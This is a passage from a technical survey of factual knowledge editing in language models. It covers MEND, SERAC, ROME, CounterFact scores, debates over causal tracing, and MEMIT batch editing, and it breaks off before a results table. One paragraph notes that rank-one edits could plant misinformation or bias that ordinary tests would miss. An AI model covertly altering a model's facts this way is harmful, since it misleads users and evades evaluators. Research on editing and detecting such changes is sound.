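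Even in these numbers, practice edits take people little work to produce, because the edits need not be true and programs can generate the answers and reword the questions. One of MEND's examples moves the birthplace of the writer Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley to Addis Ababa. The effort of training an editor is also spread over every later edit, so an editor is a reasonable choice for an operator with many corrections but a poor one for somebody with a single outdated name to fix.

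The edits used in training still have to resemble the requests the editor will later receive. There is no reason to expect an editor trained only on rewordings to handle "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" correctly. SERAC did well on such questions partly because its training included them.

Mazzia and colleagues point out another limitation of KnowledgeEditor and MEND, which is that both depend on the weights of the model they were trained with. An editor learns to turn the original model's gradients into weight changes. After one edit, the model's weights are slightly different, so it produces activations and gradients that the editor was not trained on. A series of edits moves the weights further from the originals, and each new edit becomes less reliable. MEND's decline from 98% to 67% came instead from edits interfering with one another, because MEND calculated all 125 edits from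 the original weights and then added them.

Small changes to the original model may do little harm to later edits. Mitchell and colleagues edited the prime minister of India and then the prime minister of the UK in the same model, and both edits worked. De Cao and colleagues found that repeating a failed edit raised KnowledgeEditor's success on questions from 94.65% to 99.23%, even though its training had never included a second step. The share of other predictions that stayed the same fell from 98.73% to 97.79%. Neither test covers the hundreds of corrections that a model might need over a year.

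Replacing the language model with a new version is a bigger change and generally requires retraining the editor. SERAC avoids both problems because it does not use the model's weights. Adding edits one at a time produces the same store as adding them together, and one trained SERAC system worked almost equally well with T5 models of different sizes.

Editor networks remain in use. Mazzia and colleagues describe MALMEN, a successor to MEND that can edit thousands of facts at once. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) still lists hypernetworks and external stores among the main approaches to editing, alongside methods that first locate a fact in the model and then edit the weights there.

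## Moving the Space Needle to Paris with a rank-one edit

An editor network must train on many practice edits before it can make a real one. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), avoids this training by reusing the rank-one update that Bau and colleagues had applied to image generators. ROME changes one matrix in a GPT model. In the running example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and the edit should make it answer "Paris".

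ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W₂, as the memory. The key is the vector that enters this matrix, and the value is the vector that comes out:

k = σ( W₁ γ(h + a) ), v = W₂k

In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600, so W₂ contains 10.24 million weights. Dai and colleagues had looked for a few neurons in BERT that carry a fact. ROME uses the whole vector of activations as the key, so no single neuron needs a clear meaning.

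The edit changes layer 18 of the model's 48 layers, counting from zero. Meng and colleagues chose this layer by causal tracing, which disturbs a run of the model and then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer.

### Finding the key for the Space Needle

GPT-2 XL splits "Needle" into the tokens "Need" and "le". ROME takes the key at "le", the last token of the subject, because this is the first position where the model has seen the whole name. The vector there also depends on any text before the name. ROME therefore averages over several contexts:

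k\* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is "Space Needle" and each xⱼ is a short piece of random text that the model generates. The paper's implementation notes give N as 20, with ten prefixes of five tokens and ten of ten tokens, although its main text gives 50. The exact number hardly matters, since using 60 prefixes, or adding ten much longer ones, changed ROME's overall test score by at most 0.1. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the score from 89.2 to 86.1.

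Since a token in a GPT model can't attend to later ones, the key at "le" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is located in the city of" or "was designed by". After the edit, the layer returns the same new value in both cases, so that value has to include everything the layer contributes about the Space Needle, not just its city.

### Finding a value that produces "Paris"

Nobody knows in advance which 1,600 numbers mean "located in Paris", so ROME searches for them by gradient descent. It runs the model on the prompt, replaces the layer's output at "le" with a trial vector z, and adjusts z to reduce

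L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z( "Paris" | xⱼ + p ) + λ KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

where p is the prompt about the city, P_z is the model's prediction when the layer outputs z, and P is its original prediction. The first term is small when "Paris" is probable after the prompt, whichever prefix comes before it.

The second term uses another prompt, p′, "Space Needle is a", and penalises any change in what the model predicts next, to keep the Space Needle the same kind of thing. Without this term, a vector that turned the Space Needle into a French newspaper might score just as well. Meng and colleagues call this kind of change essence drift. They set λ to 100 and limit the search to 20 steps. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the best z becomes the value v\*.

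### Writing the pair into the matrix

The last step is the update already derived for image generators:

W₂′ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − W₂k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Bau and colleagues had to search for Λ in the image generators because nonlinear steps followed the matrix. A GPT model adds the output of W₂ straight to the token's hidden state, so the formula gives Λ directly. The update can alter every weight in the matrix, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

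The edited layer returns exactly v\* for the averaged key. In a real sentence, the key at "le" differs a little from the average, so the output is only close to v\*. If the key for another Seattle landmark overlaps with k\* after weighting by C⁻¹, its output also shifts by part of the same change.

A whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card. KnowledgeEditor and MEND take about a tenth of a second per edit, but they first need hours or days of training.

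### What the edit needs besides one sentence

To use ROME, the user has to mark which words are the subject. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) lists this requirement among ROME's assumptions. Marking the subject is easy in "The Space Needle is located in the city of Paris" but harder in a request to make a chatbot more positive about vaccines, which SERAC could handle. Someone also has to choose which layer to edit for each new model.

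The largest requirement is the key statistics, C = KKᵀ. Nobody has a list of the keys that the layer received in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C by running random Wikipedia articles through the model and recording the key at every token, not only at names. C needs to be estimated only once per layer.

It is unclear how much text was used for ROME. The ROME paper reports 100,000 key vectors, but *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual amount at about 44 million tokens per layer, which takes around 1.5 hours for one layer of GPT-2 XL. The follow-up to ROME, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), describes 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, collected as for ROME. If each sample is a passage of about 440 tokens, 100,000 samples would match the 44 million tokens.

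Most of that work seems unnecessary. The formula contains C⁻¹, which exists only if the sample includes 6,400 independent keys. Gupta and colleagues found that edits were worse with the bare minimum, but that 12,800 tokens gave nearly the same results on GPT-2 XL as the full 44 million. To be safe, they recommend ten times the minimum, 64,000 tokens, which a graphics card can process very quickly. In practice, people still tend to run the full computation. *LOKI* reports build times of 34 to 75 minutes per layer for Llama-3-8B, a newer model, on an A100 graphics card.

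### Why zsRE missed the damage

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, a question-answering dataset that both De Cao and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues had used. Each record contains a fact to insert, phrased as a question and answer, along with a rewording of the question and one unrelated question. In one record, the fact is that the Panzer 58 tank entered service in 1958, and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) explains that the rewordings come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back.

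Across 10,000 records, ROME made the new answer the most probable one 99.8% of the time for the original question and 88.1% of the time for the rewording. A version of MEND trained on zsRE scored 99.4% on the original question and did better than ROME on the rewording, at 99.3%.

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly. After editing, accuracy was between 23.2% and 24.9% for every method, so none appeared to do noticeable harm on this test. This fits Meng and colleagues' objection to drawing unrelated questions at random, since editing a fact about a tank is unlikely to change the model's answer about a strike by Australian farm workers. The low starting accuracy weakens the test further, because an edit can't cause new errors on the three-quarters of questions the model already got wrong.

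The inserted facts in this version of zsRE are also true, so some of the new answers may have needed only a small push.

### CounterFact

To fix both problems, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts about 20,391 subjects. In one record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two paraphrases, including "Gazi University is headquartered in", test generalisation. Ten more prompts test specificity by asking about neighbouring subjects, in this case other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Meng and colleagues found these neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for subjects that share the old answer. The neighbours' keys are likely to resemble the edited subject's key, which makes them the hardest cases for a rank-one edit.

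Let o be the old answer and o\* the new one. The main scores are percentages of prompts that meet these conditions after the edit:

- Efficacy score (ES): P(o\*) > P(o) on the exemplar.
- Paraphrase score (PS): P(o\*) > P(o) on the paraphrases.
- Neighbourhood score (NS): P(o) > P(o\*) on the neighbouring subjects, for which o is still right.

The overall score S is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

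A harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. A method with scores of 100, 100 and 10 has an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 25, so a method with low specificity can't get a high overall score.

Two further scores apply to longer generated text. The fluency score measures the variety of word pairs and triples, so it drops when the text becomes repetitive. The consistency score compares the vocabulary of the text with Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new answer is true. For Gazi University, those would be articles about organisations that really have their headquarters in Glasgow.

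### How the editors compared

The table gives results for single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. "Retrained" means Meng and colleagues trained the editor network again on CounterFact examples.

| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
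| Capped fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor, retrained | 18.1 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 383.0 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND, retrained | 14.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 570.0 | 33.2 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

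Before any edit, the model already ranks the false answer above the true one for 22.2% of the exemplars, and it ranks the answers correctly for only 78.1% of the neighbouring subjects. ROME's 75.4% on those neighbours is therefore a drop of 2.7 points from the unedited model. The average gap between the two probabilities on the neighbours shrank a little more noticeably, from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

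Plain fine-tuning changed W₂ in a single layer until the new answer was very probable, but the model then often gave that answer a higher probability than the correct one for neighbouring subjects too. Specificity fell by nearly 38 points here, compared with an apparent loss of one point for the same method on zsRE.

The cap on weight changes prevented most of this damage, but the model often went back to the old answer when the wording changed.

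Knowledge neurons barely worked, with an efficacy score only 6.5 points above the unedited model's. One likely reason is that the method makes a fixed change to a few columns of W₂ without checking whether this changes the answer. ROME instead searches for a value that does change it. The neurons may also respond to many subjects, which would explain why the edits made the model's text more repetitive even when they failed.

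KnowledgeEditor and MEND were originally trained on continuing passages from Wikipedia, not on inserting false facts. Their edits generalised only moderately and changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. Retraining the editors on 10,000 CounterFact records fixed the generalisation but made the edits far less specific. After an edit by the retrained MEND, the model preferred the false answer for 94.5% of the neighbouring subjects. The editors seem to have learned to promote the new answer wherever a prompt has the right form. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for fine-tuning but ran both editors with default settings, so some tuning might have helped the editors.

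The ranking was similar on the larger GPT-J. In tests on 2,000 records, ROME scored 99.9 for efficacy, 99.1 on paraphrases and 78.9 on neighbours, compared with the unedited model's 83.0 on neighbours. Fine-tuning did even more damage than before, lowering the neighbourhood score to 10.3. Capped fine-tuning kept a neighbourhood score of 78.6 but scored only 47.9 on paraphrases. ROME's overall score was 91.5 on GPT-J, and 87.4 and 88.2 on two smaller versions of GPT-2.

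ROME's lead came partly from weak fine-tuning baselines. Gangadhar and Stratos gave fine-tuning some of the help that ROME gets by putting random text before the prompt, much like ROME's prefixes, and adding the 15 most similar facts from a training set, which the model should leave unchanged. This raised the overall score on GPT-2 XL from 65.1 to 83.1, closing about three-quarters of the gap to ROME. On zsRE, their version scored 51.4 to ROME's 47.9. The method needs related facts, and theirs came from the same collections as the test, but it shows that fine-tuning needn't damage neighbours as badly as it did in the table. ROME is still a common baseline, including in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

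CounterFact's three main scores also don't measure whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject, which ROME seems especially likely to do. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects. Since ROME gives the Space Needle the same new value in every sentence, its height or architect could change along with its city. The "is a" prompt offers only limited protection against this.

### Pierre Curie, physician

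Longer generated texts show more about an edit than a comparison of two probabilities does. On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish between knowing a fact and merely saying it. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's directions from Berlin to the tower should lead to Rome, and in their test they did.

The edit that changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine shows the same differences between the methods. Plain fine-tuning also changed how the model described Robert Millikan's work, and capped fine-tuning lost the edit when the prompt changed. With KnowledgeEditor, GPT-2 XL kept repeating the word "medicine". With MEND, it described Curie as working in medicine after one prompt, but after another it generated text in which he discovered the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel. With both editors, the model also described Millikan as a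 medical scientist.

After the ROME edit, the model described Curie as working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and credited him with the first vaccine. It still placed Millikan in astronomy.

After an edit that put New York's Liberty Island in Scotland, the model mentioned Loch Lomond nearby, which is a sensible inference. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one text from GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard part of Microsoft Office. This is essence drift, which the second term is supposed to prevent. The sample text from GPT-J after the same edit still described it as a game.

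Another edit stated that the musician Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", meaning pastoral music, but the single sentence used for the edit didn't specify that sense of the word. After the edit, GPT-2 XL linked him to pastoral novels, and GPT-J described him as grazing livestock.

### What human readers preferred

Fifteen volunteers compared texts from GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit, after capped fine-tuning, and with no edit. For each of 50 false facts, three volunteers read the fact and chose the texts that were most and least consistent with it, then the most and least fluent texts.

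Raters judged the ROME text more consistent than the text from capped fine-tuning in about 64% of comparisons, 1.8 times as often as the reverse. Capped fine-tuning was a fairly weak baseline for consistency. It had the second-best overall score in the table, but plain fine-tuning came closer to ROME on the automatic consistency score, with 40.5 against ROME's 41.9.

The volunteers judged capped fine-tuning more fluent than ROME by a ratio of 1.3 to 1. The two methods had almost identical automatic fluency scores, so those scores didn't capture the difference that readers noticed. After one ROME edit changed a man into a baseball player, the model wrote that "the outfielder was the outfielder who signed with the Marlins". The ratio comes from only 150 judgements, so the true difference in fluency could easily be somewhat larger or smaller.

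### Invented details and misuse

Meng and colleagues present ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical tool for large-scale updates. It edits one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. They did not test whether it could change logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

They are more concerned about fabricated details in an edited model's output. The exemplar mentions neither Joseph Lister nor a vaccine. The model generated details that would fit a physician, in the same confident tone as the rest of its text. An edit that corrects a real error could also lead the model to surround one true statement with plausible false ones. They warn against relying on large language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings.

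Someone could also use the method to make a model spread misinformation or bias. ROME's specificity would help them, because a model with one false answer and nearly all its other answers unchanged will pass most ordinary tests.

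## Does finding where a fact is recalled show where to edit it?

ROME changes one MLP layer and takes its key at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues arrived at both choices through causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The method saves every hidden state along the way.
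- In the corrupted run, the method adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the sentence describes, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
- The restored run starts with the same noise, but at one token and one layer the method puts back the hidden state from the clean run. The later layers then carry on as usual.

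Let P(o) be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P\*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*ₕ(o) its probability after restoring the hidden state h. Then

total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

indirect effect of h = P\*ₕ(o) − P\*(o)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4. Repeating this for every token and layer maps the states that carry information about the answer.

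### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large indirect effects. This was bound to happen, because the model reads its prediction from the final token. The surprise was a second group of states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring only the state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.)

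To separate the parts of a layer, they restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. The results therefore point to a stretch of MLP layers, although ROME edits only one.

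In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that an early state helps only if the middle MLP layers can still process it, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers.

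From this they inferred that the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of the subject to its last token's hidden state. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

In some exceptions to the pattern, the decisive states were at the first word of the subject's name rather than the last. They were at "Windows" for Windows Media Player and at "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. The last word of either name does little to identify the company involved.

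As a check, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, next to layer 17, the centre of the window of MLP layers where tracing had found the strongest effect. This agreement seemed to confirm that tracing had found where to edit, but both results were averages over many facts.

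### Testing one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly through the model's 28 layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time. For many facts, the effect of restoration peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change in GPT-J. It peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others.

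They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured success by

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the new answer has become certain.

If facts are easiest to change at the layers where tracing finds them, the tracing effect at a layer should correlate positively with the rewrite score there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

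A regression supported the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

These figures are less decisive than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than its failure at the last layer. Nearly every edit succeeded at the other layers, so there was hardly anything for tracing to predict. The scores on paraphrases are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

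The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE questions, and when facts were located by setting states to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing added 0.2 points. Information being spread thinly over the whole model therefore can't fully explain the result.

### Why the averages agreed

Suppose tracing locates three facts at layers 3, 6 and 9, but all three are easiest to edit at layer 6. If the tracing curves are broad enough to overlap, their average and the average editing curve both peak at layer 6. Yet an engineer who edited each fact at its own tracing peak would choose a worse layer for two of the three.

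Real tracing results vary from fact to fact in much this way. Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact. Restoring that state raised the average probability of the right answer to 19.5%, more than restoring layer 15 for every fact did. Some of that gain comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements, but the gain is also consistent with the wide spread of peaks in GPT-J.

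The position of the average peak also depends on how many layers the method restores at once. With a ten-layer window, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. This favours layer 5 over the layers before it. Hase and colleagues found that smaller windows moved the peaks towards the first and last layers.

They object only to using tracing to choose the layer. Tracing also drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

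### Four altered editing tasks

Inserting a false fact differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that were closer to it. One of their facts is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, which an ordinary edit changes to Sweden. The altered tasks were:

- Tracing Reversal, which makes the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run.
- Fact Erasure, which makes "Spain" less probable.
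- Fact Amplification, which makes "Spain" more probable.
- Fact Forcing, which adds noise to the university's name, as in tracing, and makes the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They ran each task with four methods: ROME, capped fine-tuning of one layer, capped fine-tuning of five layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. For Tracing Reversal, Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification, tracing results never explained more than 1.5 percentage points of the variance in rewrite scores beyond what the choice of layer already explained. The Fact Erasure result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that tracing finds where the model stores a fact, because deleting a fact should depend on where it is stored.

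Fact Forcing was a partial exception. The explained variance rose by 3.2 points, from 63.4% to 66.6%, with capped fine-tuning of five layers, but by only 0.3 points with ROME. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, had made little difference in the other tasks. Editing a model to answer questions about a scrambled name has no practical use, and even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

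They explain that edits can succeed at layers away from the tracing peak because each layer of a transformer adds information to the hidden state, and a large enough change at one layer may override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture about the middle layers. If any of those layers could store a given fact, there is no reason to expect an edit to work best in the one that stores it now. The GPT-J results therefore weaken the case for using tracing to choose a layer more than they weaken the 2022 account of how the model recalls facts. But they extend the conjecture, because ROME also raised the probability of the new answer when it edited layers well outside the middle.

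The best layer also depends on what an edit should preserve. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by checking how well the edited model still predicted descriptions of the subject it had generated before the edit. On this measure, editing later layers generally did better than editing early ones, the opposite of the trend in their other scores.

### Finding the lookup instead of the answer

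In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply that localisation can help if it identifies the right components. Causal tracing measures only how a component affects the final answer, so it may pick out components that retrieve a fact already present in the hidden state and turn it into output. Editing those components could leave the model able to recall the fact when the question is in another format.

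They looked instead for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's hidden state. For a set of athletes in three sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer, and selected the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

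Guo and colleagues made the edit by fine-tuning only the selected components. The fine-tuning raised the probability of the new answers and penalized damage to the model's handling of other facts and ordinary text. They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared it with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model.

Their results for causal tracing agree with those of Hase and colleagues, since editing the components it selected often worked no better than training the whole model. Editing the lookup layers worked better, most clearly on multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the edits. When they changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes this way, the model's accuracy in choosing the new sport on these questions was more than 40% above that from editing any other selection of components.

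They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. This comparison was informative for only one of their tasks. When they changed every athlete in a sport, the original answers were easy to relearn whichever components they had edited, and in CounterFact the original answers were too hard to relearn.

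The study doesn't contradict the results from GPT-J, because it chose components for a whole group of facts and used a different editing method. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the analysis. The comparisons included random MLP layers and all MLP layers together, but not every block of neighbouring layers, so another early block chosen by trial might have done just as well.

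### Mamba and diffusion language models

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied tracing to Mamba, a language model without attention or MLP layers. Mamba carries information from earlier tokens in a running state that it updates at every token. The researchers swapped the subject instead of adding noise, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé so that the model answered "soccer" instead of "basketball". Across 400 facts, they found the same two sites as in GPT models, at the last subject token and at the end of the prompt.

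Tracing was less clear about which of Mamba's matrices to edit, so the choice depended on editing results. Only one component, a gate that controls how much of the other signals passes through, acted mainly at the last subject token, as the MLP layers do in GPT models. This suggested editing the gate's matrix, though the gate's effects were weak. A second analysis, which blocked one path at a time, pointed to the output matrix instead. Edits to the output matrix worked best over 2,000 CounterFact facts, and edits to the gate's matrix failed suddenly in some middle layers.

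Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site arises because the model reads text in order. The end of a name is the first point where the model can recognise the whole subject, so it is a convenient place to recall facts about that subject.

More recent evidence makes this explanation less likely. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Every token in these models can attend to every other, so the last token of a name has no such advantage. Tracing still found the early site there, although the effect was weaker and more spread out. One of the models, Dream, started from the weights of an ordinary language model and might have inherited the pattern, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch and had the same site.

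Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at once and varied where they made the edits. Edits again worked best at the last subject token, and in early-to-middle layers. These layers overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by measuring the results of edits directly.

### One layer for every fact

If the best layer to edit varied a lot from fact to fact, locating each fact more precisely could still be valuable. To measure the possible gain, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a revised version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

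Choosing the best layer for each fact was usually only slightly more accurate than editing one fixed layer. On CounterFact, one fixed layer of GPT-2 XL gave 98.7% accuracy on the edited facts, while the best layer for each fact gave 100%. The gap was widest on the WikiBio dataset, where the best layer per fact scored 89.0%, the fixed layer 82.6% and the layer chosen by causal tracing 68.9%. Gemma3-12B showed the same order, with 93.0% for the best layer per fact, 85.4% for one fixed layer and 68.2% for the layer from tracing. No method of predicting the layer can beat choosing the best one after trying them all, so even perfect localisation of single facts would add little on most of these datasets. However, the comparison measures only success on the edited facts, and a different layer could be best for specificity.

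The best fixed layer also carried over from one set of facts to another, so an engineer can find it with trial edits on a sample. To avoid the trials, Datta and colleagues estimate the best layer from the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer. They report better edits than with causal tracing, using less computation.

Another practical problem with causal tracing is that the layer it identifies can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third prompt. For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the peak from layer 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but if the layer depends on the wording, it can't be where the model stores the fact for every sentence.

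Attempts to choose layers more precisely have brought modest gains so far. Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, traced the relation in a sentence instead of the subject and moved the edit from layer 17 to layer 5. Success on paraphrases rose from 40.71% to 41.07%, or about two more correct answers out of 560.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which layers of Gemma3 to edit, with the edits made by a trained network. Choosing the layers separately for each input gave the highest efficacy, at 96.00%, compared with 95.22% for causal tracing and 94.77% for always using the last three layers. Choosing per input scored lowest on the standard generalisation test, at 91.09% compared with 93.33% for causal tracing, but highest on a second generalisation test, at 76.25%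 compared with 75.01% for causal tracing and 70.90% for the last three layers.

Researchers still use causal tracing to set up an editor for a new model. *Moir* (2026) averages the tracing results over 100 CounterFact prompts for each of six models, then edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. Averaging avoids the mismatch on single facts, and a small error in position matters less for a block than for a single layer. Trial edits on a similar sample would test the choice of layers directly.

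## Writing thousands of facts, at once and one after another

ROME inserts one fact, but somebody maintaining a language model might have thousands of corrections to make, either in one batch or one after another as the world changes. Batches turned out to be easier. In 2022, Meng and colleagues presented MEMIT, a method for editing in batches, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* and tested it on up to 10,000 facts.

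### Least squares with many keys

ROME requires the edited layer to return the new value exactly. The keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 numbers, so in general no matrix can meet more than 6,400 such demands at once, and the old associations would suffer well before that limit. MEMIT accepts some error on the new pairs as well as the old ones. With the old keys and values as the columns of K and V, and the new ones as the columns of K₁ and V₁, it looks for the change Δ that minimises

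‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

The best solution satisfies the same kind of equation as before, now with both sets of pairs:

(W + Δ)(KKᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = VKᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

The original matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this, and writing R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap between the new values and what the layer returns now, gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

More edits only add columns to R and K₁, so each layer needs one matrix inversion however many facts there are. Like ROME, MEMIT estimates the key statistics from Wikipedia text, but it multiplies the average of kkᵀ by a constant λ to get C. A larger λ gives the old keys more weight. In tests on GPT-J, raising λ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation, and the researchers chose λ = 15,000.

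The two-dimensional example from the image generators shows how MEMIT differs from ROME. There, C was diag(4, 1), and the key (1, 1) was supposed to return (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). The exact update achieved this but shifted the outputs for the stored keys by a total squared distance of 3.2. MEMIT's formula gives the matrix [[1, 0], [0.22, 1.89]], which returns (1, 2.11) for the new key. This is 56% of the intended change, but it reduces the total squared shift for the stored keys to 0.99. For a single key, MEMIT's update is always a scaled-down version of the exact one.

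### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also divides each edit among several MLP layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where disabling the MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect in causal tracing. The method works in two stages.

For each fact separately, MEMIT first looks for a hidden state z at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. This search resembles ROME's search for v\*, but it changes the token's whole hidden state instead of the output of one MLP layer.

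It then edits the layers in order. At layer l, the target for each fact is the layer's current output plus

r = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

where h is the current hidden state at layer 8. Layer 3 therefore aims for a sixth of the gap, layer 4 for a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 for all of the remainder. After editing each layer, MEMIT runs the model again, because the change alters the keys that later layers receive. Recalculating the gap also lets later layers make up some of what the least-squares updates missed.

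In tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Editing a group of late MLP layers or editing attention layers gave considerably worse results. These findings support the choice of an early-to-middle range of layers.

### Ten thousand facts in GPT-J

The main test inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, first from zsRE and then from CounterFact. MEMIT and MEND made all the edits at once, while ROME made them one after another. The fine-tuning baseline changed one layer, with a penalty on large weights instead of a hard cap. The zsRE columns show how often the right answer was the model's top prediction, and the CounterFact columns use the easier comparison between two answers.

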